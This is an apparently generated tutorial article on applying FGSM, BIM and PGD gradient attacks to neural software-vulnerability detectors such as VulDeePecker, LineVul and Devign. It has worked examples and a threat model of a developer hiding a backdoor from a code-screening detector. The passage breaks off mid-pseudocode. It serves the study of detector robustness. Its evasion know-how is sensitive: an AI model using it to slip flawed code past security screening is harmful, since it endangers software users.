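# FGSM and BIM attacks on deep-learning software vulnerability detectors

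## What does a deep-learning vulnerability detector read, and what counts as an attack on it?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its developers did not intend, such as crash or run the attacker's code. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue, sorts these flaws into numbered types. For example, CWE-476 is the null pointer dereference, in which a program tries to access memory through a pointer that points to nothing. *A systematic literature Review for Transformer-based Software Vulnerability detection* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counts 943 weaknesses in version 4.17 of the catalogue. A separate register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), records individual flaws in products. It gained more than 40,000 entries in 2024, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with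 Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025).

Static analysis tools search code for such flaws using rules that experts write by hand, and they raise many false alarms. A deep-learning vulnerability detector is a neural network that instead learns to recognise flaws from labelled examples. It reads source code and predicts whether it is vulnerable, or which vulnerability class (CWE type) it has.

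A small, calculated change to a neural network's input can flip its prediction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM) compute such changes from the network's gradients. Researchers devised both for images, where a pixel can become very slightly brighter. Code can't change by such small amounts, since a program calls either `strcpy` or some other function. Anyone applying these methods to a detector therefore has to make the change inside the model, where the code is already represented as real numbers.

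### From source text to a probability

Consider a short function in C:

```c
void greet(char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
}
```

The buffer holds 16 bytes, and `strcpy` copies without checking length. A name of 16 or more characters, plus the zero byte that ends every C string, runs past the end of the buffer. This is a stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121).

Russell, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning*, built a detector simple enough to follow by hand. Their program first splits the code into tokens, the units the model works with, using a vocabulary of only 156. Each keyword, operator and separator has its own token, security-relevant library calls map to generic tokens, integers are split into digits, and every other name becomes the same placeholder. The function above becomes 23 tokens,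 seven of them from the second line: `char`, placeholder, `[`, `1`, `6`, `]`, `;`. Renaming `buf` or `name` would not change this input.

Each token has a number, its place in the vocabulary. These numbers are only labels, so token 58 is not "slightly more" than token 57. The network therefore learns an embedding matrix during training, which assigns each token a vector of real numbers called its embedding. This is the first representation of the code in which a small change makes sense. Russell and colleagues found that 13 numbers per token worked best. The function is now an array of 23 rows and 13 columns, or 299 real numbers, before padding brings every input to 500 rows.

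The network then processes the array much as it would an image. It slides 512 filters along the array, each covering nine tokens at a time, and keeps each filter's strongest response. One window runs from the digit `1` of the buffer's size to the second argument of `strcpy`, so a filter can respond to a small buffer followed closely by an unchecked copy. The response does not establish that the two belong together, because both names are the same placeholder. Two further layers and an output layer turn the 512 responses into a probability that the function is vulnerable, which is then compared with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, an output of 0.9 flags `greet` and an output of 0.4 does not.

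On real-world code, Russell and colleagues got their best results by passing the 512 responses to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The forest's output changes in jumps, so FGSM and BIM have no useful gradient to follow. These attacks apply to the version that is a neural network from end to end.

### The main designs

Other detectors differ mostly in what they cut from the program and how they connect the pieces. *VulDeePecker* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2018) starts from calls to library functions. For each call, it collects the statements that affect the call's arguments into a "code gadget". For calls that take in outside data, VulDeePecker instead collects the statements that the arguments affect. In the paper's example, one `strcpy` call yields eight lines, four from the function that contains it and four from `main`. The system then renames variables to VAR1,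 VAR2 and so on, and converts the tokens to vectors with word2vec, a separately trained method that gives similar vectors to tokens found in similar surroundings. It trims or pads the result to 50 tokens for a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence in both directions.

Transformers, which weigh every token against every other, came next. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, trained a transformer of 125 million parameters to fill in hidden tokens and spot replaced ones, using functions in six programming languages that did not include C. Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022), in *LineVul*, trained CodeBERT further on labelled C and C++ functions. Their tokeniser keeps common words whole and splits rare ones, so the function name `unPremulSkImageToPremul` becomes eight pieces, one of them "Image". The model represents each piece as a vector of 768 numbers, combines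 it with a vector for the piece's position, and passes the result through 12 transformer blocks. A single linear layer then classifies the function as vulnerable or not, using a threshold of 0.5. Because this design keeps names, an attacker has more to alter than with the placeholders that Russell and colleagues use.

Graph networks keep the structure that a flat sequence loses. In *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) represent a function by its syntax tree and add edges for the order of execution, the flow of data between variables and the order of the tokens. Each node starts with a word2vec vector of 100 numbers for its code, plus a numerical label for its type, and then repeatedly exchanges information with its neighbours. The node vectors are the most natural place for a small numerical change, because an edge either exists or does not.

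Which of these models is most common depends on the years surveyed. Shimmi, Okhravi and Rahimi (2025), in *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection*, reviewed 98 studies from 2018 to 2023 and found that graph-based models were the most common. Kaniewski and colleagues collected 227 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 that use language models, 106 of them from 2024. They count CodeBERT as a large language model and find that most studies still treat detection as classification. According to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), newer generative models can also describe a flaw in words or point to the code responsible. The loss over generated words also has a gradient, so an attacker could in principle use FGSM and BIM on these models, but only with access to their weights.

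Researchers still build small detectors. Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network*, report that their network performs almost as well as large language models a hundred times its size. Seas, Fitzpatrick and Hamilton (2026) returned to a convolutional network, which labels C code with either a CWE category or "clean". Their paper, *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning*, has the same title as the one by Russell and colleagues.

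### How researchers score a detector

A detector can go wrong in two ways. It can miss a flaw (a false negative, FN) or raise a false alarm (a false positive, FP). With TP for flaws it correctly flags and TN for sound code it correctly passes, the usual measures are:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real flaws that the detector flags
- false-negative rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall
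- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Attack studies quote accuracy most readily, but it can be high even when recall is poor if few functions in the data are vulnerable.

### The datasets

Experiments on FGSM, BIM and competing attacks repeatedly use four datasets of C or C++ code. The datasets differ most in who decided which functions are vulnerable.

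| Dataset | Language | Size | Share vulnerable | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draper VDISC | C, C++ | 1.27 million functions | about 6.5% | three static analysers |
| SARD | C, C++ | 9,851 programs in VulDeePecker's selection | varies by selection | test programs marked good, bad or mixed |
| Devign | C | 58,965 functions | about 47% | security researchers, by hand |
| BigVul | C, C++ | 264,919 functions | about 4.5% | code changes that fixed a CVE entry |

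Draper VDISC is the open-source part of the data that Russell and colleagues assembled, drawn from GitHub and the Debian Linux distribution. They ran the analysers Clang, Cppcheck and Flawfinder over it and counted 149 of the 390 types of finding as likely vulnerabilities. A detector trained on these labels learns to imitate the three tools, including their mistakes. The dataset's classes are also uneven. Buffer overflows (CWE-120, 121 and 122) make up 38.2% of the findings, the broader memory-bounds class CWE-119 18.9%, CWE-476 9.5%, and CWE-469 (misuse of pointer subtraction to calculate a size) only 2.0%. The remaining 31.4% are a mix of other types.

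The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), which the US standards institute NIST maintains, holds production code and many programs written to contain a known flaw. The labels are reliable, as Li and colleagues found only six errors when they checked 1,000 of the gadgets they had labelled from it. But the code is repetitive. Russell and colleagues took 121,353 functions from Juliet, a NIST suite of synthetic test cases, and only 11,896 remained after they removed duplicates and near-copies.

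For Devign, four professionals spent about 600 hours sorting code changes from the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg into those that fix a vulnerability and those that do not. The labels don't specify the class of vulnerability, so the dataset supports only yes-or-no detection. BigVul, introduced in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, also labels the class and covers 91 CWE types. To build it, Fan, Li and colleagues (2020) traced 3,754 CVE entries to their fixes in 348 projects and recovered the functions as they were before the fixes. Later studies often use filtered versions of BigVul, such as LineVul's, which has 188,636 functions.

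A detector's accuracy before any attack depends on the choice of data. The convolutional network of Russell and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.84 on Juliet and 0.54 on code from Debian and GitHub. For buffer errors, VulDeePecker missed 5.1% of the vulnerable gadgets from SARD but 16.9% of those from real products. LineVul reached an F1 score of 0.91 on BigVul, but *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) compared BigVul with PrimeVul, a newer benchmark, and concluded that results on BigVul greatly overstate what code models can do.

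### Loss and the input gradient

Training needs a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. This is the loss, and detectors generally use cross-entropy. For an input x with correct label y and a network with weights θ, it is

L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x, θ),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. If a detector gives `greet` a 0.9 probability of being vulnerable, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.4 it is about 0.92. With two possible answers and a threshold of 0.5, the verdict turns wrong once the loss passes log 2, or about 0.69. Raising the loss far enough and changing a correct verdict are then the same thing.

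A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each of a set of numbers changes. Training keeps the data fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights, ∇θL, to change the weights and lower the loss. FGSM and BIM keep the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the input, ∇xL, to change the input and raise the loss. The same backward calculation through the network yields both gradients.

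For code, "the input" has to mean the embeddings, because the token numbers are only labels. Ignoring padding, the gradient for `greet` has 299 entries, one for each number in its array. If an entry is 2.0, adding 0.01 to the corresponding number raises the loss by roughly 0.02. A perturbation, written δ, is an array of such additions, and FGSM and BIM both use the gradient to choose it.

Input gradients also have uses other than attacks. Fu and Tantithamthavorn tested them, under the name saliency, as one way to locate the faulty line in a flagged function. Saliency and the other comparison methods placed a vulnerable line among their ten highest-ranked lines in 52% to 58% of cases, compared with 65% for the transformer's attention weights.

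### Who attacks, and with what aim

An attack has to be judged against a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and can do. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) separates poisoning, which corrupts a model through its training, from evasion, which feeds misleading inputs to a finished model, and from attacks on privacy. FGSM and BIM are evasion attacks when used against a finished detector. They are also white-box attacks, because the attacker needs the model's weights to compute gradients. Access to the weights is realistic for a detector that its makers have published, but much less so for one behind a company's interface.

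An attacker with black-box access sees only the detector's outputs. Mercuri, Saletta and Ferretti (2023) describe such a case in *Evolutionary Approaches for Adversarial Attacks on Neural Source Code Classifiers*. A malicious developer wants to slip a backdoor into a shared repository where a detector screens every contribution. The developer can submit code and see the resulting probability, but may change the code only in ways that preserve what it does. Mercuri and colleagues searched for variants that pushed the probability from Russell and colleagues' network under 0.1, well below the 0.5 threshold.

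For the backdoor to succeed, the detector must miss a flaw. An attacker might also want the detector to flag sound code, because repeated false alarms waste reviewers' time until they start ignoring it. If the detector names a vulnerability class, an attack can also change the prediction from one CWE type to another. This counts as an error, but a milder one, because the code is still flagged.

Mercuri and colleagues avoided gradients because the numbers a model computes from code generally cannot be converted back into code. An embedding-space attack, the form that FGSM and BIM take here, changes the vectors inside the model, and the changed vectors may not correspond to any program that someone could write. A code-level attack, which the repository scenario requires, changes the source text but preserves the program's behaviour, including the flaw.

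Both kinds share the same yardsticks. Clean accuracy is the share of correct predictions on unaltered inputs, and accuracy under attack is the share on the same inputs after perturbation. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs, usually those first classified correctly, whose prediction changes. If the attacker targets every correctly classified input and leaves the rest alone, then

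accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

If an attack succeeds on 40% of the samples that a detector classifies correctly, a clean accuracy of 90% drops to 54% (0.90 × 0.60). If an experimenter attacks only the vulnerable functions that the detector flagged, the same formula applies to recall, and accuracy may hardly change.

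## How do FGSM and BIM compute a perturbation?

An attacker who has a detector's weights wants the perturbation δ that raises the loss most while changing no number in the input by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The task is to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖∞, the maximum norm, is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ. For code, x is an array of embeddings or some other layer of real numbers inside the model. A deep network's loss is too irregular for an exact solution. FGSM replaces it with a straight-line approximation and solves that in one step. BIM takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

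### FGSM

Write g for the gradient ∇xL(θ, x, y) and g₁ to gₙ for its entries. Close to x,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The budget limits each δ separately, so the attacker can maximise each product on its own. If an entry of the gradient is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, −ε. The perturbed input is therefore

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇xL(θ, x, y)),

where sign turns every positive entry into 1, every negative entry into −1 and leaves zeros alone. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this formula, with the letter J for the loss.

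The approximation also predicts that the loss will rise by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε‖g‖₁, because each entry contributes ε times its absolute gradient. An entry with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 2, since ε limits each entry separately and moving one less would not let another move more. This depends on the choice of norm. If the limit were on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the best δ would point along the gradient, and entries with larger absolute gradients would move further. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2018) derives the general rule.

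### A linear example

Suppose a toy detector takes four numbers x as input and computes a score z = w·x + b, with weights w and bias b = −0.3. It gives the code a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z) of being vulnerable, so a positive score means "vulnerable" and a negative one "not vulnerable". The code is vulnerable, and the attacker can change each number by at most ε = 0.2.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
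|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Input | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.306 | 0.191 | −0.115 | −0.382 |
| FGSM perturbation | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Perturbed input | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The original score is 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.12 + 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.48, which gives a probability of 0.618. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.618) times the weights, so each component has the opposite sign to its weight. After the perturbation, the score is 0.24 − 0.20 − 0.18 + 0.40 − 0.30 = −0.04, which gives a probability of 0.490, and the detector misses the flaw. The score falls by 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 1.0) = 0.52.

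No other perturbation within the budget lowers the score as far. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which is the kind of model used here. The predicted rise in the loss is slightly too low (0.20, against an actual 0.23) because cross-entropy is curved even though the score is linear, but this doesn't change which direction is best. Of the 16 ways to add or subtract 0.2 from each of the four numbers, only FGSM's pushes the score below zero.

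Goodfellow and colleagues also ran FGSM on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25 and pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### Why many small changes add up

The attacker needed a fairly large ε because the input had only four numbers, whereas real inputs have thousands. If a linear score has n weights with an average absolute value of m, FGSM shifts the score by εmn while changing each number by at most ε.

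With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score can shift by about 0.3 for an input of 299 numbers, the size of the array for `greet`. For the padded array of 500 rows and 13 columns, which has 6,500 numbers, the score can shift by 6.5, enough to lower a probability of 0.99 to 0.13. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, randomly adding or subtracting 0.01 for each of the 6,500 numbers would typically shift the score by only about 0.08.

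Networks with more inputs per neuron normally start training with smaller weights, whose typical size falls as 1/√n. The shift a perturbation causes then grows as √n, rather than in proportion to n, as Goodfellow and colleagues concluded it can. Going from 299 numbers to 6,500 therefore multiplies the shift by about 4.7 instead of 22. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this √n growth for common feedforward networks before training. In their image experiments it persisted after training, though stronger regularisation (penalties that keep the gradients small) weakened it.

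The argument so far assumes that the loss is nearly linear around the input. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this near-linearity is the main reason neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption on image classifiers made of linear pieces. They drew a line from each image to its FGSM version and computed exactly where the network passed from one piece to the next. The line crossed many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction did. The gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average, so the pieces were not even roughly parallel.

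This is strong evidence against linearity as a description of these networks, but weaker evidence against FGSM as a method. FGSM works if the loss rises enough by the end of the step, even if the gradient varies a lot along the way. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched the damage they measured, in experiments that focused on perturbations too small to see. With larger perturbation budgets, these predictions can be less accurate.

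### BIM

BIM limits that risk by checking the gradient again after each short step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, define it as

x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇xL(θ, xₖ, y))),

where α is the step size. The clipping function pulls any number that has left the range from x − ε to x + ε back to the nearest end of it. An entry that starts at 0.5 with ε = 0.2 may move between 0.3 and 0.7, so a step to 0.25 becomes 0.3. The range always refers to the original input, so the total change stays within ε however many steps the attack takes. For images the function also keeps each pixel between 0 and 255. Embeddings have no such natural limits.

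In the linear example, BIM with α = 0.05 lowers the score from 0.48 to 0.35, 0.22, 0.09 and finally −0.04. After four steps it reaches the same point as FGSM. The gradient grows slightly, but its signs never change, so every step goes in the same direction. On a linear model, BIM therefore takes more computation than FGSM without improving the attack.

The attacker must also choose enough steps for the attack to use its budget. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. With ε = 16 that is 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to reach the limit. If the steps add up to less than the budget, BIM can look weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports such a case for classifiers of cybersecurity data. Ten steps of 0.01 did less damage than FGSM, and the iterative attack caught up only at step sizes of 0.05 and above.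 Ten steps of 0.01 can change a number by at most 0.10, a third of a budget of 0.30. At least for the larger budgets, this is a simpler explanation than the paper's, which attributes the weakness to clipping, because clipping leaves an overshooting number exactly on the limit. The paper recommends setting α to ε divided by the number of steps, which lets the steps add up to the full budget.

### When to stop

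*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) notes that BIM can stop as soon as the model makes an error or continue past it. *Gradient Similarity* (Dhaliwal and Shintre, 2018) calls the version that stops at the first error BIM-A and the one that runs a fixed number of steps BIM-B. It compares both versions with FGSM on handwritten digits (ε = 0.3) and on a two-class set of colour photographs (ε = 0.1), with at most ten steps.

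| Attack | Accuracy, digits | Average change, digits | Accuracy, photographs | Average change, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 98.5% | – |
| FGSM | 9.0% | 5.74 | 0% | 5.43 |
| BIM-A | 0.5% | 2.49 | 0% | 1.32 |
| BIM-B | 0.5% | 4.62 | 0% | 4.42 |

The average change is the Euclidean length of the perturbation on misclassified inputs. Stopping early roughly halved it for the digits and cut it by 70% for the photographs, without lowering the error rate. BIM-A leaves the input just across the boundary between two answers, whereas BIM-B pushes it further into the wrong region. Readers can therefore infer little about perturbation size from a low accuracy figure for "BIM" unless they know the stopping rule.

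### Where FGSM and BIM part

For an input where the two methods disagree, let a detector's score depend on a single number u:

z(u) = 50(u − 0.1)² − 0.2.

The code is again vulnerable, and the input starts at u = 0, where the score is 0.3 and the detector is right. The slope there is −10, so a small increase in u lowers the score. With ε = 0.3, FGSM moves to u = 0.3 in one step. The score would be −2.7 if it followed the tangent line, but the curve turns upwards before that point and the actual score is 1.8, so the attack has made the detector more confident in the correct answer.

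BIM with α = 0.05 moves to u = 0.05, where the score is −0.075, so it succeeds after one step. If it continues, it reaches the lowest point of the curve at u = 0.1, with a score of −0.2, and stays there because the slope is zero. FGSM would also have succeeded with a smaller ε, between about 0.04 and 0.16, so a larger ε can be worse for a one-step attack.

Experiments show the same effect. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used a one-step method closely related to FGSM to attack a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 30.8% at ε = 2 and 27.2% at ε = 8, then rose to 29.5% at ε = 16. In *Optimization of Communication Signal Adversarial Examples by Selectively Preserving Low-Frequency Components*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed the effect in a single radio signal. As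 they kept more of a perturbation's frequency components, the model's prediction changed to a wrong label and then back to the original one.

Small steps do not entirely remove the problem. In the curved example, BIM with α = 0.15 goes to u = 0.15, where the score is −0.075 and the detector is wrong. The slope there has the opposite sign, so the next step returns to u = 0, and the attack alternates between the two points indefinitely. BIM-A succeeds after one step, while BIM-B succeeds if it runs nine steps but fails if it runs ten. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) attributes this kind of failure to the sign function, which makes every step the same length however flat the loss is, so the attack may never converge even on a simple bowl-shaped function.

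Dhaliwal and Shintre's results on Android malware suggest that this matters in practice. Each app feature in their data is either 0 or 1, so they adapted the attacks to flip features. Their version of FGSM flips every feature with a positive gradient at once, which lowered the malware detector's accuracy from 91% to 50%. Flipping the most promising feature and stopping at the first error lowered accuracy to 0% with a single flip per app. But when they let the same procedure run for ten steps, accuracy was 25%, so later flips must have undone errors that earlier ones had caused.

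### PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form of BIM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α·sign(∇xL(θ, xₖ, y))),

where Π replaces a point outside the permitted region with the nearest point inside it. For the maximum norm this is the same as clipping. For other norms it is a different operation, which is why PGD is the more general method.

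In practice, BIM and PGD differ mainly in where they start. BIM starts at the original input x, while PGD usually starts at x + ξ, where each entry of ξ is a random number between −ε and ε. The attacker can restart PGD several times and keep the best result. However, the names are not used consistently. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the simplest PGD as starting with no perturbation, which is the same as BIM.

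A random start helps when the gradient at the original input is uninformative. If that gradient is exactly zero, BIM without a random start never changes the input. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and Papernot, 2017) found that a network trained against one-step attacks can develop small irregularities in its loss near the training data, which make the linear approximation inaccurate there. A small random step gets the attack past them. Repeated steps seem to matter more than a random start. FGSM can reach only the corners of the permitted box, where every entry has changed by exactly ε (unless some gradients are zero), while a random start lets it reach the interior too. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the advantage comes from using several steps to find a good corner, not from reaching the interior.

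Neither FGSM nor BIM is guaranteed to find the perturbation that raises the loss most. Mądry and colleagues searched for stronger perturbations by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better. This evidence comes from image classifiers, and it does not rule out a rare, much stronger perturbation that gradient-based attacks miss.

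### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The formulas so far are untargeted: they raise the loss for the correct label y and accept any wrong answer. A targeted attack picks the wrong answer t in advance and lowers the loss for that label instead:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇xL(θ, x, t)).

BIM and PGD change in the same way, with a minus sign before α and t in place of y.

For a detector that has only two labels, "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable", the two forms give the same perturbation. If the correct label has probability p, the wrong one has probability 1 − p. The losses for the two labels are −log p and −log(1 − p), and their gradients, −∇p/p and ∇p/(1 − p), point in opposite directions. The gradients also differ in length, but the sign function discards length, so raising the first loss and lowering the second produce the same step. In the linear example, the gradient is −0.382w for "vulnerable"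 and 0.618w for "not vulnerable".

With more than two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks can differ widely. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produced uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another, so Kurakin and colleagues introduced a version of BIM that targets the class the model considers least likely. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, they report that at ε = 16 the classifier's accuracy was 25.9% under ordinary BIM and 0.7% under the least-likely version. An untargeted attack on a detector that names CWE types could similarly just replace one type with another, so someone hiding a backdoor would choose "not vulnerable" as the target.

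### What each attack costs

The computation each attack requires can be measured in gradient computations, each consisting of a forward and a backward pass through the network. FGSM uses one per input. BIM and PGD use one per step, so PGD with restarts uses the number of steps times the number of starts. BIM-A often uses fewer than its maximum, and checking for an error adds little computation because the forward pass for the next gradient already gives the prediction. In the curved example, BIM-A succeeds after one gradient computation, the same as FGSM. The steps of one run must be done in order, but restarts can run in parallel.

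Mądry and colleagues measured how much the extra computation strengthens an attack. They attacked a digit classifier they had trained to resist PGD, with ε = 0.3.

| Attack | Gradients per input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

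For 10,000 inputs, the attack in the bottom row computes 20 million gradients, while FGSM computes only 10,000. On a harder set of colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues found a wider gap between FGSM and a multi-step attack, using less computation. A similarly trained network had 87.3% accuracy on clean inputs, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. FGSM may be enough against an undefended network. It alone reduced an ordinary digit classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

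Some of the computation in long runs is avoidable. With a fixed step size and no new randomness, each point determines the next, so an attack that returns to an earlier point repeats the same loop until its steps run out. *Stop Walking in Circles!* uses this to end such runs early without weakening the attack.

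## Where in a code model is the perturbation added?

An attacker can apply FGSM or BIM at several points between the source text and the detector's prediction. Each point allows different changes, so the choice affects how much the attack degrades the detector's performance and how to interpret the drop.

### Why token numbers do not work

Suppose a tokeniser gives `strcpy` the number 417. The model uses this number only to fetch row 417 of its embedding matrix. Adding 0.3 gives 417.3, which rounds back to 417 and fetches the same row. Adding 1 fetches row 418, which might belong to a bracket or to a fragment of an unrelated name.

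The loss is therefore a step function of a token's index. Its gradient is zero between jumps, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged there. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) also note in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* that the derivative with respect to a token's index is zero almost everywhere. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) still lists the discreteness of tokens as an obstacle to gradient-based attacks.

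An experimenter could still convert the token IDs to floating-point numbers, shift them and round the results. Shifts below 0.5 would leave every token unchanged. A shift of 1 would replace each token with its neighbour in the vocabulary, but no gradient would determine the direction of the shift, so any loss of accuracy would show only that the detector fails on scrambled text.

### Embeddings and word vectors

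The perturbation is usually added to the token embeddings, one layer in from the tokens themselves. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) perturbed the word embeddings of a recurrent network that classified texts such as film reviews. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) did the same with transformers for English text, and *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (Li, Wu and Zhao, 2022) did so with CodeBERT and a related model of code. If the input has n tokens and each embedding has d numbers, the embeddings form an n × d array E, and the perturbation δ has the same shape.

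All three papers perturb embeddings to train better models, not to attack finished ones. They also limit the perturbation's Euclidean length rather than the size of each entry, so their steps follow the gradient instead of its sign.

Some detectors, such as VulDeePecker, get their vectors from word2vec before the network runs. These vectors are then the network's input, so attack software written for images needs little change. The calculation is the same as for a trained embedding layer, but word2vec sets the scale of the numbers.

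The scale of a trained embedding layer isn't fixed. Miyato and colleagues point out that a model trained to withstand perturbations of limited size could therefore learn very large embeddings, making the perturbations negligible. They prevent this by normalizing each coordinate to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the vocabulary, weighting words by their frequency.

An attack could also add the perturbation at a later layer, but not at every one. Classifiers built on CodeBERT usually classify code using only one of the last transformer block's output vectors, the one for a marker at the start of the input. The gradient with respect to every other token's output vector from that block is therefore zero. A perturbation of the code tokens has to be added early enough for the remaining blocks to carry its effect to the marker.

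### Relaxed one-hot vectors

A token can also be written as a one-hot vector, a row with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. If Z stacks these rows and V is the embedding matrix, then E = ZV gives the same embeddings as the lookup but can be differentiated with respect to Z. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to E, the gradient with respect to Z is GVᵀ. The entry in row i and column j of GVᵀ is the dot product of row i of G with the embedding of token j. This entry estimates how fast the loss rises as the attacker mixes token j into position i. Yefet and colleagues use these estimates in DAMP to choose new variable names.

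Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, let the entries take any value from 0 to 1, provided each row adds up to 1. A position can then be 70% one name and 30% another, and its embedding is the weighted average of the two. They write the perturbed program as

P′ = (1 − z)·P + z·u,

where P holds the original one-hot rows, u the replacement rows, and z a number from 0 to 1 for each position, which says how far the replacement takes over. The entries of z may add up to at most k. PGD adjusts z and u together, and random sampling then turns the fractions into definite tokens. Srikant and colleagues tested this on models that summarise Python and Java programs, not on vulnerability detectors.

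The maximum norm is a poor fit for one-hot vectors. Replacing a token changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so every substitution is exactly 1 away from the original, and any ε below 1 rules out all substitutions. FGSM would instead change the entry for almost every token in the vocabulary by a small amount at every position. A limit on the number of changed positions, such as k, describes an edit to a program much better.

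### Node features in a graph

In Devign, the node vectors take the place of the embeddings. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, developed a method that repeatedly adds gradient-based perturbations to node features during training. It works for classifying whole graphs, and Devign classifies each function as a graph.

One column of Devign's array holds each node's syntactic type as a number. The network uses this number directly rather than using it to look up an embedding, so its gradient can be nonzero, and FGSM will then change it. But a fractional type such as 12.1 is as meaningless as a fractional token ID such as 417.3, so the attack should leave that column unchanged.

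*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists other places to add a perturbation: the network's weights, the edges, or the hidden embeddings at every layer. Changing the weights alters the detector rather than its input, so it is not an evasion attack. Changing the edges is closer to what happens when someone edits code. In *NatGVD*, Rath, Qi and colleagues (2025) attack graph-based detectors with code transformations that preserve behaviour but change the graph's structure. An attack on node features keeps every edge in place, so it can't show whether a detector is sensitive to structural changes.

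The arrays at the different entry points vary greatly in size:

| Entry point | Example | Array for one function |
|---|---|---|
| Trained embeddings, small network | `greet` in the network of Russell and colleagues | 23 × 13, or 500 × 13 with padding |
| Trained embeddings, transformer | a CodeBERT detector | 512 × 768 |
| Fixed word2vec vectors | VulDeePecker | 50 rows, one per token |
| Relaxed one-hot vectors | `greet`, with a vocabulary of 156 | 23 × 156 |
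| Node features | Devign | one row of 101 numbers per node |

### The embedding-space attack, step by step

Let f be everything in the detector after the embedding lookup. The attack is then:

```
t  = tokenise(code)            # n whole numbers
E0 = V[t]                      # n × d, the original embeddings
M  = rows that may change      # n × 1, each entry 1 or 0
E  = E0
repeat K times:
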